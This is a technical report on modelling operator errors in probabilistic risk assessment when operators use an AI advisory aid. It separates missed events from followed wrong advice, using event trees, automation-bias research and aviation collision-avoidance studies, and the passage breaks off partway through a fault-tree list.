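# Modelling Operator Errors with AI Aids: Separate Failure Events for Missed Events and Wrong Advice

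## Event trees, human failure events and automation bias

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) identifies how accidents could happen at a hazardous installation and estimates their likelihood and consequences. Engineers developed much of its practice for nuclear power plants, and the petroleum industry uses a similar method called quantitative risk assessment. Operators can contribute to accidents, for example by failing to start a pump or by shutting a valve that should stay open. Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies such failures and estimates their probability.

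Many operators now work with an automated or AI aid that monitors the process, diagnoses faults or recommends actions but leaves the decision to them. These operators can fail in two main ways: by missing a real event because the aid did not flag it, or by following wrong advice. The two failures can affect the same plant quite differently, so the calculated risk depends on how the analyst represents them in the risk model.

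### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree begins with an initiating event, which is something that disturbs normal operation and calls for a response. From there it branches at each system or person that could succeed or fail, and every path ends in an outcome, or end state. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, uses a parachute jump as the illustration in its glossary of risk terms. In words, the tree looks like this:

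- Jump → main chute works → jumper floats to the ground
- Jump → main chute fails → reserve chute works → jumper floats to the ground
- Jump → main chute fails → reserve chute fails → casualty

Each branch carries a probability, and that probability is conditional. It applies given everything that has already happened on the path. The figure for the reserve chute is therefore the chance that it fails on a jump where the main chute has already failed, which may be a good deal higher than its failure rate over all jumps. The frequency of the worst path is a product:

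$$f(\text{casualty}) = f(\text{jump}) \times P(\text{main fails} \mid \text{jump}) \times P(\text{reserve fails} \mid \text{jump, main fails})$$

An example with invented numbers shows how much the condition matters. Suppose a skydiver jumps 200 times a year, the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps, and the reserve fails once in every 100 times the jumper needs it. The casualty frequency is 200 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.002 per year. Now suppose one careless person packs both chutes, so a bad main chute makes a bad reserve more likely, and the reserve fails once in every 10 times the jumper needs it. The casualty frequency becomes 0.02 per year, ten times as high, although the design of both chutes is the same.

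The first factor in the product is a frequency, measured in events per year, and the others are probabilities, which have no unit. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which the NRC lists as a mistake. Its glossary also gives an extreme example of conditional probability. If a reactor loses its outside power supply and its emergency diesel generators also fail, the electrically driven cooling pumps are certain to fail, however reliable they are.

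A fault tree runs in the opposite direction from an event tree, starting with one failure and working down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. The two diagrams connect at the headings across the top of the event tree, which in the parachute case are "main chute" and "reserve chute". Each heading is the starting point of a fault tree, according to *Top event* in the NRC's web glossary. Immediately below "reserve chute" are its two direct causes of failure, not deploying and tangling. Further down are a broken rip cord, a failed automatic activation device and a dead battery. The analyst stops at basic events, where data run out and further breakdown would add nothing.

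Causes in a fault tree combine through AND and OR gates. In another example from the NRC, five pumps form two systems. The first system fails if pump A, B or C fails, the second fails if D or E fails, and the whole arrangement fails only if both systems do. The smallest combinations of pump failures that cause this, called minimal cut sets, are AD, AE, BD, BE, CD and CE. Basic events can be human errors as well as hardware failures, so a cut set can combine a human error with a broken pump.

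### Human failure events and their probabilities

The standard term for a human error in a risk model is a human failure event (HFE). *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Definitions of Human Failure Events in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2014) reports the definition from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose standard governs much PRA practice. Under that definition, an HFE is a basic event in which a component, system or function fails or becomes unavailable because someone did nothing or did the wrong thing. An HFE can be a node in a fault tree or a branch in an event tree.

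An error is a human failure event (HFE) only if it causes the loss of a function. An operator who presses the wrong button and corrects the slip within seconds has made an error but not caused an HFE. Boring notes that people recover from many errors and that others do not affect how the event ends, so analysts screen them out. He also objects to the phrase "human error" because it suggests that the person is the ultimate cause, when the situation usually makes the mistake likely.

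The human error probability (HEP) of an HFE is the probability that plant staff, in a given situation, fail to take the required action or take a wrong one. Where observations are plentiful, it is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. The phrase "in a given situation" makes this a conditional probability, as the vertical bar does in the parachute formula. For example, an operator's probability of failing to start a pump with thirty minutes available and a clear alarm is a different HEP from the probability with three minutes and a misleading alarm.

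HRA produces these events and numbers for the PRA in stages, which NRC's 2005 reference guide *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes for nuclear plants. Analysts identify the actions that matter after an initiating event by reading the emergency procedures and training material, watching simulator exercises and talking through accident scenarios with operators. They then define an HFE for each needed action, specific to the plant and the accident sequence, and place it in the model close to the equipment or function that the failure makes unavailable.

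The last step is quantification, which covers both the operator's failure to recognise that an action is needed and the failure to carry it out properly. Analysts often start with deliberately high probabilities, which the guide says should never be below 0.1 for a single human failure event, and then study in detail only the events that turn out to contribute most to the risk. An aid that diagnoses faults mainly affects recognition. A good aid makes recognition faster and more reliable, while a wrong one can mislead the operator without reducing their ability to carry out the action.

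The NRC wrote its guide for reactors at full power and did not intend it as a set of requirements, so a chemical plant has to borrow from it with some care. According to Boring, nuclear analysts tend to start from hardware failures and ask which of them a person could cause, whereas petroleum analysts often start from a study of the operator's tasks and ask which mistakes would matter. Ideally both methods would identify the same events, but they do not always. It makes sense to use both when an operator has an AI aid, because the hardware list shows which functions the plant must not lose and the task study shows when the operator turns to the aid.

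### Automation bias as a cause

Automation bias is using an aid's output in place of one's own checking. The term comes from research on aircraft automation in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. The aviation industry had introduced automated aids largely to reduce human error, but Skitka argued in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the work, that the aids may instead create new types of error and new opportunities for error.

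Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when people follow the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. Human reliability analysts use the same two words more broadly, which causes a lot of confusion. Skitka also tested whether omission errors were more than ordinary inattention. In a laboratory task, students with an aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students working without one.

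*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies both error types, omission and commission, to cases outside the cockpit. In the first fatal U.S. accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, did not step in. This is close to a pure omission error, although the driver had also ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The UK Post Office case, which involved no AI, is nearer to commission. The Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault.

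According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. The review also links this bias to complacency, the lapse in monitoring that occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A risk analyst therefore has reason to expect some bias in almost any control room with an aid that is usually right.

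The event tree should not include "operator biased" as an event with its own probability, because automation bias is a mechanism that can cause a failure, whereas an HFE is the failure itself. Engineers already make this distinction for hardware. In the NRC's terms, an electrical short in a motor winding is a failure mechanism, and the pump's failure to start is the failure mode that appears in the model with its own probability. Boring describes human error in the same way, separating the conditions and mechanisms that shaped it from the resulting failure, which carries the HEP.

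If an analyst added a node for automation bias anyway, its "failure" branch would often lead to a safe end state, because the aid is usually right and an operator who accepts its advice unchecked then does what the plant needs. When the aid is wrong, the same bias could produce either a missed event or a harmful action, and the analyst could not tell from the node which had occurred. The "not biased" branch would not be safe either, since the students who worked without an aid still sometimes missed an event.

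Even a simple commission error can have several explanations. Skitka designed scenario studies to find out whether people who follow bad advice never look at the other information, look at it but discount it, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. A designer who wants to prevent the error needs to know which explanation applies. In the event tree, all three lead to the same outcome, in which the operator has taken the wrong action and a function is lost. The analyst uses what is known about bias in the reasoning behind the HEP and in the written record that supports the event.

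### A cooling failure with an AI aid

In an example process plant, cooling water removes the heat from a chemical reaction. The initiating event is a fall in cooling flow, and the operator should respond by starting the standby pump. If the operator does not start it and the vessel gets too hot, an automatic quench injects a liquid that stops the reaction. Without an aid, the event tree has three paths.

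| Operator starts standby pump? | Automatic quench works? | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Cooling resumes |
| No | Yes | Reaction stops, batch lost |
| No | No | Vessel overheats |

The plant then installs an AI aid that reads the alarms and recommends actions. The operator still decides and can still see the flow and temperature readings on the panel. If the aid detects the fall in flow and recommends the standby pump, it works as intended.

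The AI aid may also fail to alert the operator to a problem. An operator who watches the readings can still catch it, but one who has come to rely on the aid for alerts may not start the pump. The quench is still in service as a barrier.

The aid may also misdiagnose the alarms as a leak in the quench line and advise the operator to close the quench valve. Closing it disables the automatic backup while the cooling flow is still falling. The standby pump is then the only protection left, and the operator who should start it is busy with a leak that does not exist. In both cases the aid is wrong and the operator trusts it, but the aid's silence affects the "standby pump" column of the event tree, whereas its advice to close the valve disables the quench and may well affect the pump too.

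Turning the two stories into a calculation takes several steps, and their order matters. The analyst first settles the terms, because "omission" and "commission" mean different things to psychologists and to reliability analysts. The analyst then lists the aid states, meaning everything the aid might do when cooling flow falls, and chooses which pieces of wrong advice need their own commission events. Each event needs a stated condition before anyone can give it a probability. The analyst must also work out how the events depend on one another, since an operator whom the aid has misled once may well make the next mistake for the same reason. After these steps, the analyst can do the calculation, and the result helps to decide which events can share a single entry in the model.

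## Two meanings of omission and commission

Psychologists who study automation bias classify an error as an "omission" or "commission" by what the aid did before it, while reliability analysts classify it by what the operator did to the plant. The labels often agree, so an analyst can use both literatures for some time before noticing the mismatch.

### Sorting errors by what the aid did

Researchers on automation bias call an operator's error an omission if the aid was silent and a commission if the aid gave a wrong directive. Skitka's laboratory task is an example. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. One group had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong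 directive on another six.

A student who did not respond to a missed event scored an omission. Any response, even the wrong button, showed that the student had noticed the event, so the experimenters did not count it as an omission. A student who followed a wrong directive scored a commission. Students with the aid averaged 2.44 omissions out of six, against 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also averaged 3.92 commissions out of six.

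The wrong directives in this task always told students to do something, but an aid can also wrongly report that no action is needed. An operator who accepts that report without looking at the panel has used the aid's output in place of a check, just as the students did, so the error belongs with the commissions even though the operator never touches a control. A false "no action needed" differs from silence because it gives the operator a reason to stop looking, though one could argue that the aid has simply failed to detect the event in both cases.

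### Sorting errors by what the operator did

Human reliability analysis defines errors of omission and commission without mentioning an aid. The NRC's 2005 guide defines an error of commission as a human failure event that results from an overt, unsafe action that changes the plant's configuration and leaves the plant in a degraded state. Its examples are stopping running safety-injection pumps, closing valves, and blocking signals that would start equipment automatically. An error of omission is a human failure event that results from failing to take a required action, such as starting the auxiliary feedwater equipment. The configuration stays the same or changes in the wrong way, which also leaves the plant in a degraded state.

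The guide's classic case of commission is the Three Mile Island accident, in which operators shut down all cooling water injection. They did so without advice from an aid, because they wrongly believed the system was full of water.

*Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018), a review for a group of Nordic nuclear operators and regulators, reports the definitions of commission behind two methods. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), an NRC method for finding the situations that push operators into errors, has the same definition as the guide. CESA (Commission Errors Search and Assessment), a method from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, is based on a shorter one, in which commission means performing an inappropriate action that aggravates a situation. He and colleagues consider the two definitions consistent.

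The International Atomic Energy Agency defines commission more broadly. In its 2016 *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)*, commission means either performing a required task incorrectly or performing an unrequired task that might worsen the accident or start one. Omission means failing to perform a required task.

These differences affect how an analyst labels ordinary mistakes. Suppose the operator means to start the standby pump but presses the button for a neighbouring pump, which neither helps nor harms the plant. For the IAEA this is a commission, because the operator performed a required task incorrectly. Under the CESA wording it is not, because the neighbouring pump aggravates nothing, and the only failure left is that nobody started the standby pump. The NRC guide supports either answer. Its formal definition requires a harmful change to the plant,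 but an earlier passage on operator actions also counts "performing expected actions incorrectly" as commission.

A late action can also be classed as either an omission or a commission. He and colleagues note that THERP, a widely used 1983 handbook method for estimating human error rates, treats acting too early or too late as a form of commission. But the NRC guide gives, as an example of a well-described event, operators failing to start a cooling procedure within five minutes of reaching a pressure limit. An operator who starts it in the sixth minute falls under that event, which is an omission.

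The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000) offers a simpler test. Analysts recognise a commission by whether it has made a component, system or function unavailable. An omission is a lack of action and preserves the status quo. The test works well for the quench valve, which was open until the operator closed it. It also works for the pump if "status quo" refers to the equipment and not to the vessel's temperature, which keeps rising.

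Under all of these definitions, an operator who closes the quench valve during a cooling failure makes an error of commission, and one who never touches the standby pump makes an error of omission. This report therefore uses "HRA omission" for a required action that nobody took and "HRA commission" for a harmful action that somebody took, whatever any aid advised.

### Where the labels disagree

The table below pairs each of four things the aid might do when cooling flow falls with each of three things the operator might do. In the last column, the operator closes the quench valve and leaves the pump off. The HRA label there refers to closing the valve, and leaving the pump off is a further HRA omission.

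| What the aid does | Operator starts the standby pump | Operator takes no action | Operator closes the quench valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the standby pump | Operator follows the advice. No error | Operator overlooks the advice. Bias research: no label. HRA: omission | Operator disregards the advice and blames a quench leak. Bias research: no label. HRA: commission |
| Stays silent | Operator sees the flow reading drop. No error | Operator relies on an alert that never comes. Bias research: omission. HRA: omission | Operator misses the drop in flow and closes the valve over a suspected leak. Bias research: omission. HRA: commission |
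| Wrongly reports "no action needed" | Operator trusts the flow reading instead. No error | Operator accepts the report. Bias research: commission. HRA: omission | Operator accepts that cooling is fine, then closes the valve over a suspected leak. Bias research: commission. HRA: commission |
| Wrongly advises closing the quench valve | Operator checks the quench line and rejects the advice. No error | Operator rejects the advice but loses time looking for a leak. Bias research: no label. HRA: omission | Operator follows the advice. Bias research: commission. HRA: commission |

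Eight of the twelve cells contain a failure, and only three of those eight have the same label in both vocabularies. One of the three matches is a coincidence, because the label refers to different acts. When the aid reports that no action is needed and the operator then closes the valve, the bias commission is accepting the report and the HRA commission is closing the valve.

Analysts will probably see the two meanings conflict most often when an aid wrongly reports "no action needed" and the operator does nothing. Under their own definitions, a psychologist correctly records a commission because the operator followed wrong advice, and a reliability analyst correctly records an omission because the plant did not get the pump it needed.

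The labels swap when the aid is silent and the operator improvises. In the example, the operator fails to notice the cooling problem because the aid did not announce it, which is an omission in bias research. The operator then disables the quench, which is a commission in HRA. The example depends on the operator missing the drop in flow. If the operator had noticed it and reacted with the wrong control, the plant would still have lost its quench, but Skitka's scoring would have recorded no omission, and no commission either because the aid gave no directive.

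In the remaining three cells, only HRA has a label. The operator has failed, but not by relying on the aid. These failures still belong in the risk model, but experiments on automation bias provide no rate for them.

### Probabilities under the wrong label

The confusion does the most harm when an analyst looks up a probability, such as the probability that the operator closes the quench valve after the aid has wrongly advised it. Both vocabularies class this as commission, so the analyst may search the HRA literature on commission. *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2008) collects probabilities of such errors from published studies. For example, a Swiss pilot study estimated a probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ that operators stop safety injection after a loss of coolant. That estimate is based on error rates for people following procedures under stress,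 with further indications and colleagues to help them correct a mistake. It does not account for an aid recommending the harmful action.

In Skitka's task, students followed the wrong directive about 65% of the time. That rate is not a sound estimate for a control room, because students are not trained operators and pressing a wrong button in a laboratory has little consequence. Even so, it is about 10,000 times the Swiss figure. If the aid gives the bad advice in one cooling failure out of 100 (an invented rate), the probability of losing the quench this way is 0.0065 per cooling failure with the students' figure and 0.00000064 with the borrowed Swiss figure. An analyst who used the Swiss figure would probably drop the event from the model.

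The analyst might also make the opposite error and enter 65% under an ordinary "operator closes quench valve" heading, in an event tree with no branch for what the aid does. The figure applies only after a wrong directive. Without that branch, the model predicts that operators close the valve in 65 of every 100 cooling failures, when the invented rate implies fewer than one.

Some HRA figures already include the probability of misleading circumstances. ATHEANA analysts estimate that probability separately and multiply it by the probability of the error in those circumstances. In a Japanese trial that Reer describes, operators close a relief valve that they need open to cool the reactor. The misleading circumstance is the failure of one of three water-level gauges, which has a probability of 0.088. The probability that operators make the error given that failure is 0.5, so the product is 0.044.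 The figure comparable to the probability of error given wrong advice from an aid is 0.5, because multiplying 0.044 by the probability of wrong advice would count misleading information twice.

An analyst might class the false "no action needed" either way. As an HRA omission, it looks like any other failure to start a pump. The NRC guide lists 0.001 to 0.0001 as a reasonable probability for such a failure when the cues are clear, time is plentiful, procedures and training fit the scenario, and the action is simple and familiar. The cooling example might meet all these conditions if the aid were not contradicting the cue. For confusing scenarios that crews seldom train for, and that only an aggressive crew would handle in time, the guide allows 0.5 or even 1.0.

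Classing the event as a bias commission gives it the 65% figure, which comes entirely from directives to act. Skitka also used written scenarios to test advice that no action was needed. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed, and they chose whether to shut down the reactor. They tended to follow whichever source called for action. The average scores imply that they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, but in only about 31% when it reported that all was well and the gauges indicated overheating.

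This suggests that 65% is too high for a false reassurance. However, the scenarios gave students both readings and told them how reliable each source was. A busy operator has to look at the panel to discover a conflict, and one who trusts the aid may not look. The scenarios leave out that failure to check, so 31% could be too low for a control room.

### Naming the events

It is safer to include the aid state, the operator's response and the function lost in every event's name than to add "omission" or "commission", because the next analyst may read either word in the other sense. The NRC guide already recommends a unique label for each human failure event and a description full enough to make its effect clear. This naming rule adds the aid state to those recommendations.

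Three events in the cooling example would have these names:

- Aid silent on falling cooling flow; operator does not start standby pump; standby cooling lost.
- Aid reports "no action needed" during falling cooling flow; operator accepts and does not start standby pump; standby cooling lost.
- Aid advises closing quench valve during falling cooling flow; operator closes valve; automatic quench lost.

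In the omission event, the aid is silent and the operator does not respond to a real demand, meaning a situation that requires action. The other two are commission events, in which the operator follows wrong advice to act or to hold back. These short terms are useful in discussion, but the full names go in the model.

Two of the names end with the same lost function, and a conventional risk model would probably cover both with a single event, such as "operator fails to start standby pump". He and colleagues warn that a commission can arise from a very different context than an omission, so its links to later events in the model may differ. They suggest that an analyst might combine the two probabilities in one event where neither those links nor the model's structure is affected. Because the names include the aid state, a reviewer can see which failures the analyst combined.

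The rule also covers an operator who improvises, as in the event "Aid silent on falling cooling flow; operator closes quench valve over suspected leak; automatic quench lost". This is neither an omission event nor a commission event, because the operator acted and no aid advised the action. Its probability must come from HRA methods for harmful actions, since Skitka's experiment measured only how often people missed events or followed wrong directives.

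## Listing the aid's outputs and placing them in the event tree

An event name such as "Aid silent on falling cooling flow" makes sense only against a list of everything else the aid could have done. Without an aid, the event tree for the cooling example went straight from the fall in flow to the operator. With an aid, the tree needs an extra heading between them:

- Cooling flow falls → state of the aid → operator's response → automatic quench → end state

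The aid's heading comes before the operator's because every probability in an event tree is conditional on the path before it. The operator's probability of failure depends on whether the aid has recommended starting the standby pump, recommended closing the quench valve, or stayed silent. If the tree has no heading for the aid, the analyst must enter one average for all three cases. That average becomes wrong when a software update makes the aid silent more often, even if nobody in the control room works differently. Putting the operator first would give the same totals, but the analyst would then need the probability that the aid was silent given that the operator failed, whereas simulator trials measure the probability that the operator fails given that the aid was silent.

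Aviation modellers handle pilots' eyesight in the same way. In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) simulated how pilots spot other aircraft, using a model fitted to flight tests. One parameter represents how effectively the pilot searches the sky, and it can change after an alert warns of nearby traffic. They switched the alerts off to estimate how well pilots do unaided.

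### Five aid states for a real demand

The list of aid states has to be exhaustive, so that every demand falls under some state, and mutually exclusive, so that none falls under two. Clock times help with both. Suppose the quench trips 12 minutes after the flow falls, and the operator needs 4 minutes to read the advice, check the panel and start the pump. Useful advice then has to appear by minute 8. With these invented times, the states are:

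- **Correct.** The aid's first message about the alarms appears by minute 8. It names the loss of cooling or recommends the standby pump, and nothing in it is false or harmful.
- **Too late.** The first message is just as good but appears between minutes 8 and 12.
- **Wrong diagnosis or action.** The first message appears by minute 12 and contains something false or harmful. A false "no action needed" belongs here.
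- **Silent.** The aid seems to be working and gives no message about the alarms by minute 12.
- **Visibly unavailable.** By minute 8, and before any message, the display shows that the aid is out of service.

The aid's first message determines the state of the demand. If the aid corrects itself two minutes later, the correction improves the operator's chance of recovering but does not change the demand's state. A message that recommends the standby pump and also advises closing the quench valve counts as wrong advice, because half of it would disable a barrier. The analyst will usually have to subdivide the wrong-advice state, since "no action needed" and "close the quench valve" threaten different functions.

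Late advice has its own state because the operator has the right information but too little time. An operator who hurries might still start the pump at minute 11. Late advice also calls for faster processing, rather than the better detection needed when the aid gives no advice.

Each state describes what the aid displayed without specifying the cause. An aid may be silent because a sensor failed or because it classed the alarms as noise. It may also give wrong advice while working as designed. *Report on RA Downlink Contingency Tree Study* (2007), from Europe's air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, avoids the term "fault tree" for a similar reason, since two aircraft can collide even when all the equipment meets its specification and everyone follows the correct procedures.

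Eurocontrol's study concerns the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), probably the best-analysed advisory aid. ACAS tracks the transponder signals of nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic alert and then, if a collision looks imminent, a resolution advisory on how to adjust the climb or descent. The pilot decides whether to comply. The ACASA Project's *Studies on the safety of ACAS II in Europe* (2002) puts the probability that ACAS tracks another aircraft at 0.97 for an older type of transponder and 0.995 for a newer type. ACAS would therefore give no alerts or advisories for 3% of aircraft with the older type and 0.5% of those with the newer type. The international standard also requires a probability of at least 0.90 that the equipment is tracking the other aircraft 30 seconds before the closest approach.

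### Silence and announced loss

A missed event and an aid outage are better listed separately than combined as "aid fails", even though both leave the operator without advice. When the aid misses an event, its screen looks the same as in normal operation. *Automation Bias*, a page in Hildebrandt's 2026 notes on AI in nuclear operations, describes an operator who assumes that no alert means no problem and stops actively monitoring. During an outage, an "out of service" message prompts the operator to start reading the panel.

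Operators may miss far more events when an aid fails silently than when it is visibly down. Skitka's students with an aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without an aid missed 3%. Suppose an aid fails silently in 2 of every 100 demands and is visibly down in another 8, and that the 41% rate applies to the first state and the 3% rate to the second. Operators then miss about 1.06 demands in 100. If the analyst combines the two states and uses 41% for both, the estimate rises to 4.1, nearly four times too high. Using 3% for both gives 0.3, less than a third of the correct figure.

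The 3% is probably too low for a real outage of the aid, because Skitka's unaided students had never worked with an aid. Operators who have relied on one for a year may be slower to spot a falling reading, and the plant may have cut staff when it installed the aid.

A frozen display that still shows normal values counts as silence. If a warning light comes on and the operator overlooks it, the aid still counts as visibly unavailable, and the oversight is included in the probability of the operator's response. Designers can move some demands from "silent" to "visibly unavailable", where operators are likely to do better, by adding a light that turns red when the aid loses its flow signal.

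### Three responses, and which branches to prune

Three responses follow each aid state, and the plant's condition defines them:

- **Right action.** The operator starts the standby pump in time and leaves the quench valve open.
- **No action.** The pump does not start in time and nothing else changes. An operator who presses the button for a harmless neighbouring pump ends up here too.
- **Wrong action.** The operator closes the quench valve or disables some other function, whatever happens to the pump.

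The wrong-action branch must split again on whether the operator also starts the standby pump. If the operator does, cooling resumes, but without a working quench as backup. Otherwise the vessel overheats.

The aid's five states and the operator's three responses make fifteen branches. The five right-action branches all end with cooling restored, so the analyst need not develop them further. In four states (correct, too late, silent and visibly unavailable), a wrong action means the operator closed the quench valve without being advised to. The plant's model from before the aid should already cover that error. If that model left it out for a sound reason, the analyst can usually leave it out again, though the silent state is worth rechecking because an operator who has not noticed the fall in flow may see no harm in closing the valve. That leaves six branches: no action in all five states,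 and wrong action after wrong advice.

A branch's low probability alone is a poor reason to prune it. Suppose the quench fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. If the operator does nothing, the vessel overheats only when the quench fails. If the operator closes the valve and leaves the pump off, the vessel overheats every time. The wrong-action branch could therefore be 100 times less likely than the no-action branch and add just as much to the risk.

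Eurocontrol's event tree left out equipment set to give traffic alerts only and equipment that failed to track the other aircraft. An earlier study had assumed that each problem affected 0.5% of ACAS aircraft, and calculations showed that leaving both out changed the estimated risk by less than 1%.

The same study takes another shortcut that would not suit a control room. It assumes that pilots do nothing when they get no advice, because the wider ACAS studies count separately the pilots who see the other aircraft. Eurocontrol sorted pilots into five types by whether they take note of the controller, the advisory or both, and by which they prefer. It then listed what each type does with no advice, with either source alone and with both. In all twenty cases, the pilot either follows the controller, follows the advisory or does not respond. A plant model with the same assumption would count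 every event that the aid fails to announce as missed, yet the students in Skitka's study caught more than half of such events.

### Wrong advice when nothing is wrong

All five states assume that cooling flow has already fallen. The aid also gives advice when cooling flow is normal, and some of that advice could cause the fall. Suppose the aid wrongly diagnoses a bearing fault from vibration data and advises the operator to stop the running cooling pump. If the operator complies, that action reduces cooling flow and starts the accident.

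This cannot be a branch after "cooling flow falls", because the flow was normal until the operator acted. It enters the model at the far left, as an initiating event with a frequency per year:

$$f(\text{flow lost through false advice}) = f(\text{false advice to stop pump}) \times P(\text{operator complies} \mid \text{false advice, no demand})$$

This example uses invented figures. If the aid gives this advice twice a year and operators comply one time in 20, the advice causes a loss of cooling flow 0.1 times a year. A plant that already loses cooling flow once every two years through equipment faults would then lose it 0.6 times a year. The later branches of the event tree also need separate probabilities for this accident, because an operator who has just accepted the aid's diagnosis of a bearing fault may misread the falling flow as the expected result of stopping the pump.

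False advice can also lead an operator to disable a safety system without starting an accident. If the aid reports a leak in the quench line on a normal day and the operator closes the valve, the quench is unavailable until someone reopens it. Reliability analysts call this a pre-initiator error. If it happens once a year and the valve stays shut for 88 hours, the quench is out of service for 1% of the year, which doubles its assumed failure probability from 1% to 2%. The same message can therefore enter the model as a commission event after a real demand or as an unavailable barrier before one.

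An aid has far more opportunities to give false advice than to miss a demand, because it runs all year and demands are rare. ACAS is an extreme case. It cannot tell directly whether two aircraft are on a near-collision course, so it calculates the time remaining as though they were. Eurocontrol notes that a high proportion of its alerts therefore come when there is no risk of collision. The study calls these nuisance alerts and reserves "false alert" for alerts caused by faulty equipment. Maintenance staff need that distinction, but it makes no difference in the event tree, because the pump stops either way.

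### Collisions left unresolved and collisions induced

Aviation analysts have separated the failures an aid leaves in place from the failures it causes since at least the 1990s. Drumm (1996), evaluating versions of the American equipment, used a "planned encounter", meaning the flight paths as they would have unfolded without the system. Comparing it with the paths flown with the system shows whether the system failed to prevent a near-collision or created one. Eurocontrol sorts every close encounter into four groups on the same principle:

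| | No collision with ACAS | Collision with ACAS |
|---|---|---|
| **On a collision course** | Resolved | Unresolved |
| **Not on a collision course** | Safe | Induced |

The tree for this table has one branch for each row:

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{course}) \times P(\text{unresolved} \mid \text{course}) + P(\text{no course}) \times P(\text{induced} \mid \text{no course})$$

Being on a collision course corresponds to a demand in a process plant. An induced collision occurs without a demand, as does the false advice to stop the cooling pump.

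Analysts usually report the result as a risk ratio, the risk with the system divided by the risk without it. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, this measure is accepted internationally. Studies normally count near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar simulated 500,000 encounters based on American radar data for *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009). The ACASA Project used French and British data. In the table below, 100% is the number of near-collisions that would occur if neither aircraft had the system. The American figures are for version 7.0.

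| Study and encounter | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACASA Project, one aircraft equipped | 9.2% | 13.7% | 22.9% |
| ACASA Project, both equipped | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Espindle and colleagues, both equipped and both pilots comply | 1.30% | 0.31% | 1.61% |
| Espindle and colleagues, both equipped and one pilot ignores the advice | 5.36% | 4.49% | 9.85% |

The percentages for induced near-collisions are fractions of the baseline number of near-collisions, so they need converting to conditional probabilities before they go on the branches. In the American simulations, the baseline probability of a near-collision was 0.0031 per encounter. When both pilots complied, the system left 1.3% of the dangerous encounters unresolved, so the "unresolved" branch carries 0.013. It induced near-collisions equal to 0.31% of the baseline, which is about one in 100,000 safe encounters,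 so the "induced" branch carries about 0.00001. The first probability is more than 1,000 times the second, but unresolved near-collisions outnumber induced ones only about four to one because there are over 300 safe encounters for every dangerous one.

The induced share depends on the traffic as well as on the aid. It rises with the rate of advisories and falls when the underlying collision risk is higher, as the ACASA Project explains. The project had to assume a rate of near-collisions without ACAS (3 in 10 million flying hours). It called that rate the most influential single factor in the risk ratio and declined to defend the value. A plant analyst would meet the same problem. An aid that gives false advice twice a year will look much worse, relative to the risk it removes, at a plant with one real demand in ten years than at a plant with five a year.

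The project therefore also stated induced risk as an absolute rate, about 4 near-collisions in 100 million flying hours for the first aircraft to carry ACAS. It pointed out that engineers would calculate how often any other system might cause the loss of an aircraft and require that figure to be acceptably low. A limit on total risk does not ensure this. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the international targets as 0.18 against aircraft without the system and 0.04 against aircraft with it. A system could meet either target even if it had caused every remaining near-collision.

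Aviation's two categories do not replace the aid states, because they depend on the outcome rather than the advice. Near-collisions in which one pilot ignored the advice include many where the advice was sound. The ACASA Project found that when all pilots responded slowly, the risk ratio rose from 9.0% to 63.3%, and the induced part from 3.7% to 33.7%. The system was the same, so advice that would have worked for a prompt pilot caused collisions for a slow one. Researchers can also run the same simulated encounter with and without ACAS, but nobody can replay a real cooling failure with the same operator and no aid, so the plant analyst has to compare groups of operators and record what the aid displayed.

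### The equivalent fault tree

The same logic can be applied downward from the accident. Eurocontrol's tree uses three types of gate. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of events that must all occur, using conditional probabilities where the events are linked. An exclusive OR gate adds the probabilities of events that cannot occur together. An ordinary OR gate adds the probabilities of events that can occur together, then subtracts the overlap.

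Eurocontrol illustrates the gates with a man who wears a belt six days a week and braces on Sundays. The belt fails with a probability of 0.000821 on a day when he wears it, and the braces with a probability of 0.004103, about five times as high. If his trousers fall down, the belt is still more likely to be the cause, because he wears it six times as often. The state of the aid plays the same role as the day of the week. Operators may rarely fail when the aid is correct, but the aid is correct in most demands, so that branch can still contribute a good deal to the total failure probability.

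For the cooling example, the top event is "vessel overheats after cooling flow falls". An exclusive OR gate joins seven AND gates. The list leaves out the pruned branches and assumes that the standby pump runs once someone starts it.

- Aid correct AND operator does not start pump AND quench fails
- Aid too late AND operator does not start pump AND quench fails
- Aid silent AND operator does not start pump AND quench fails
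- Aid visibly unavailable AND operator does not start pump AND quench fails
- Aid reports "no action needed" AND operator does not start pump AND quench fails
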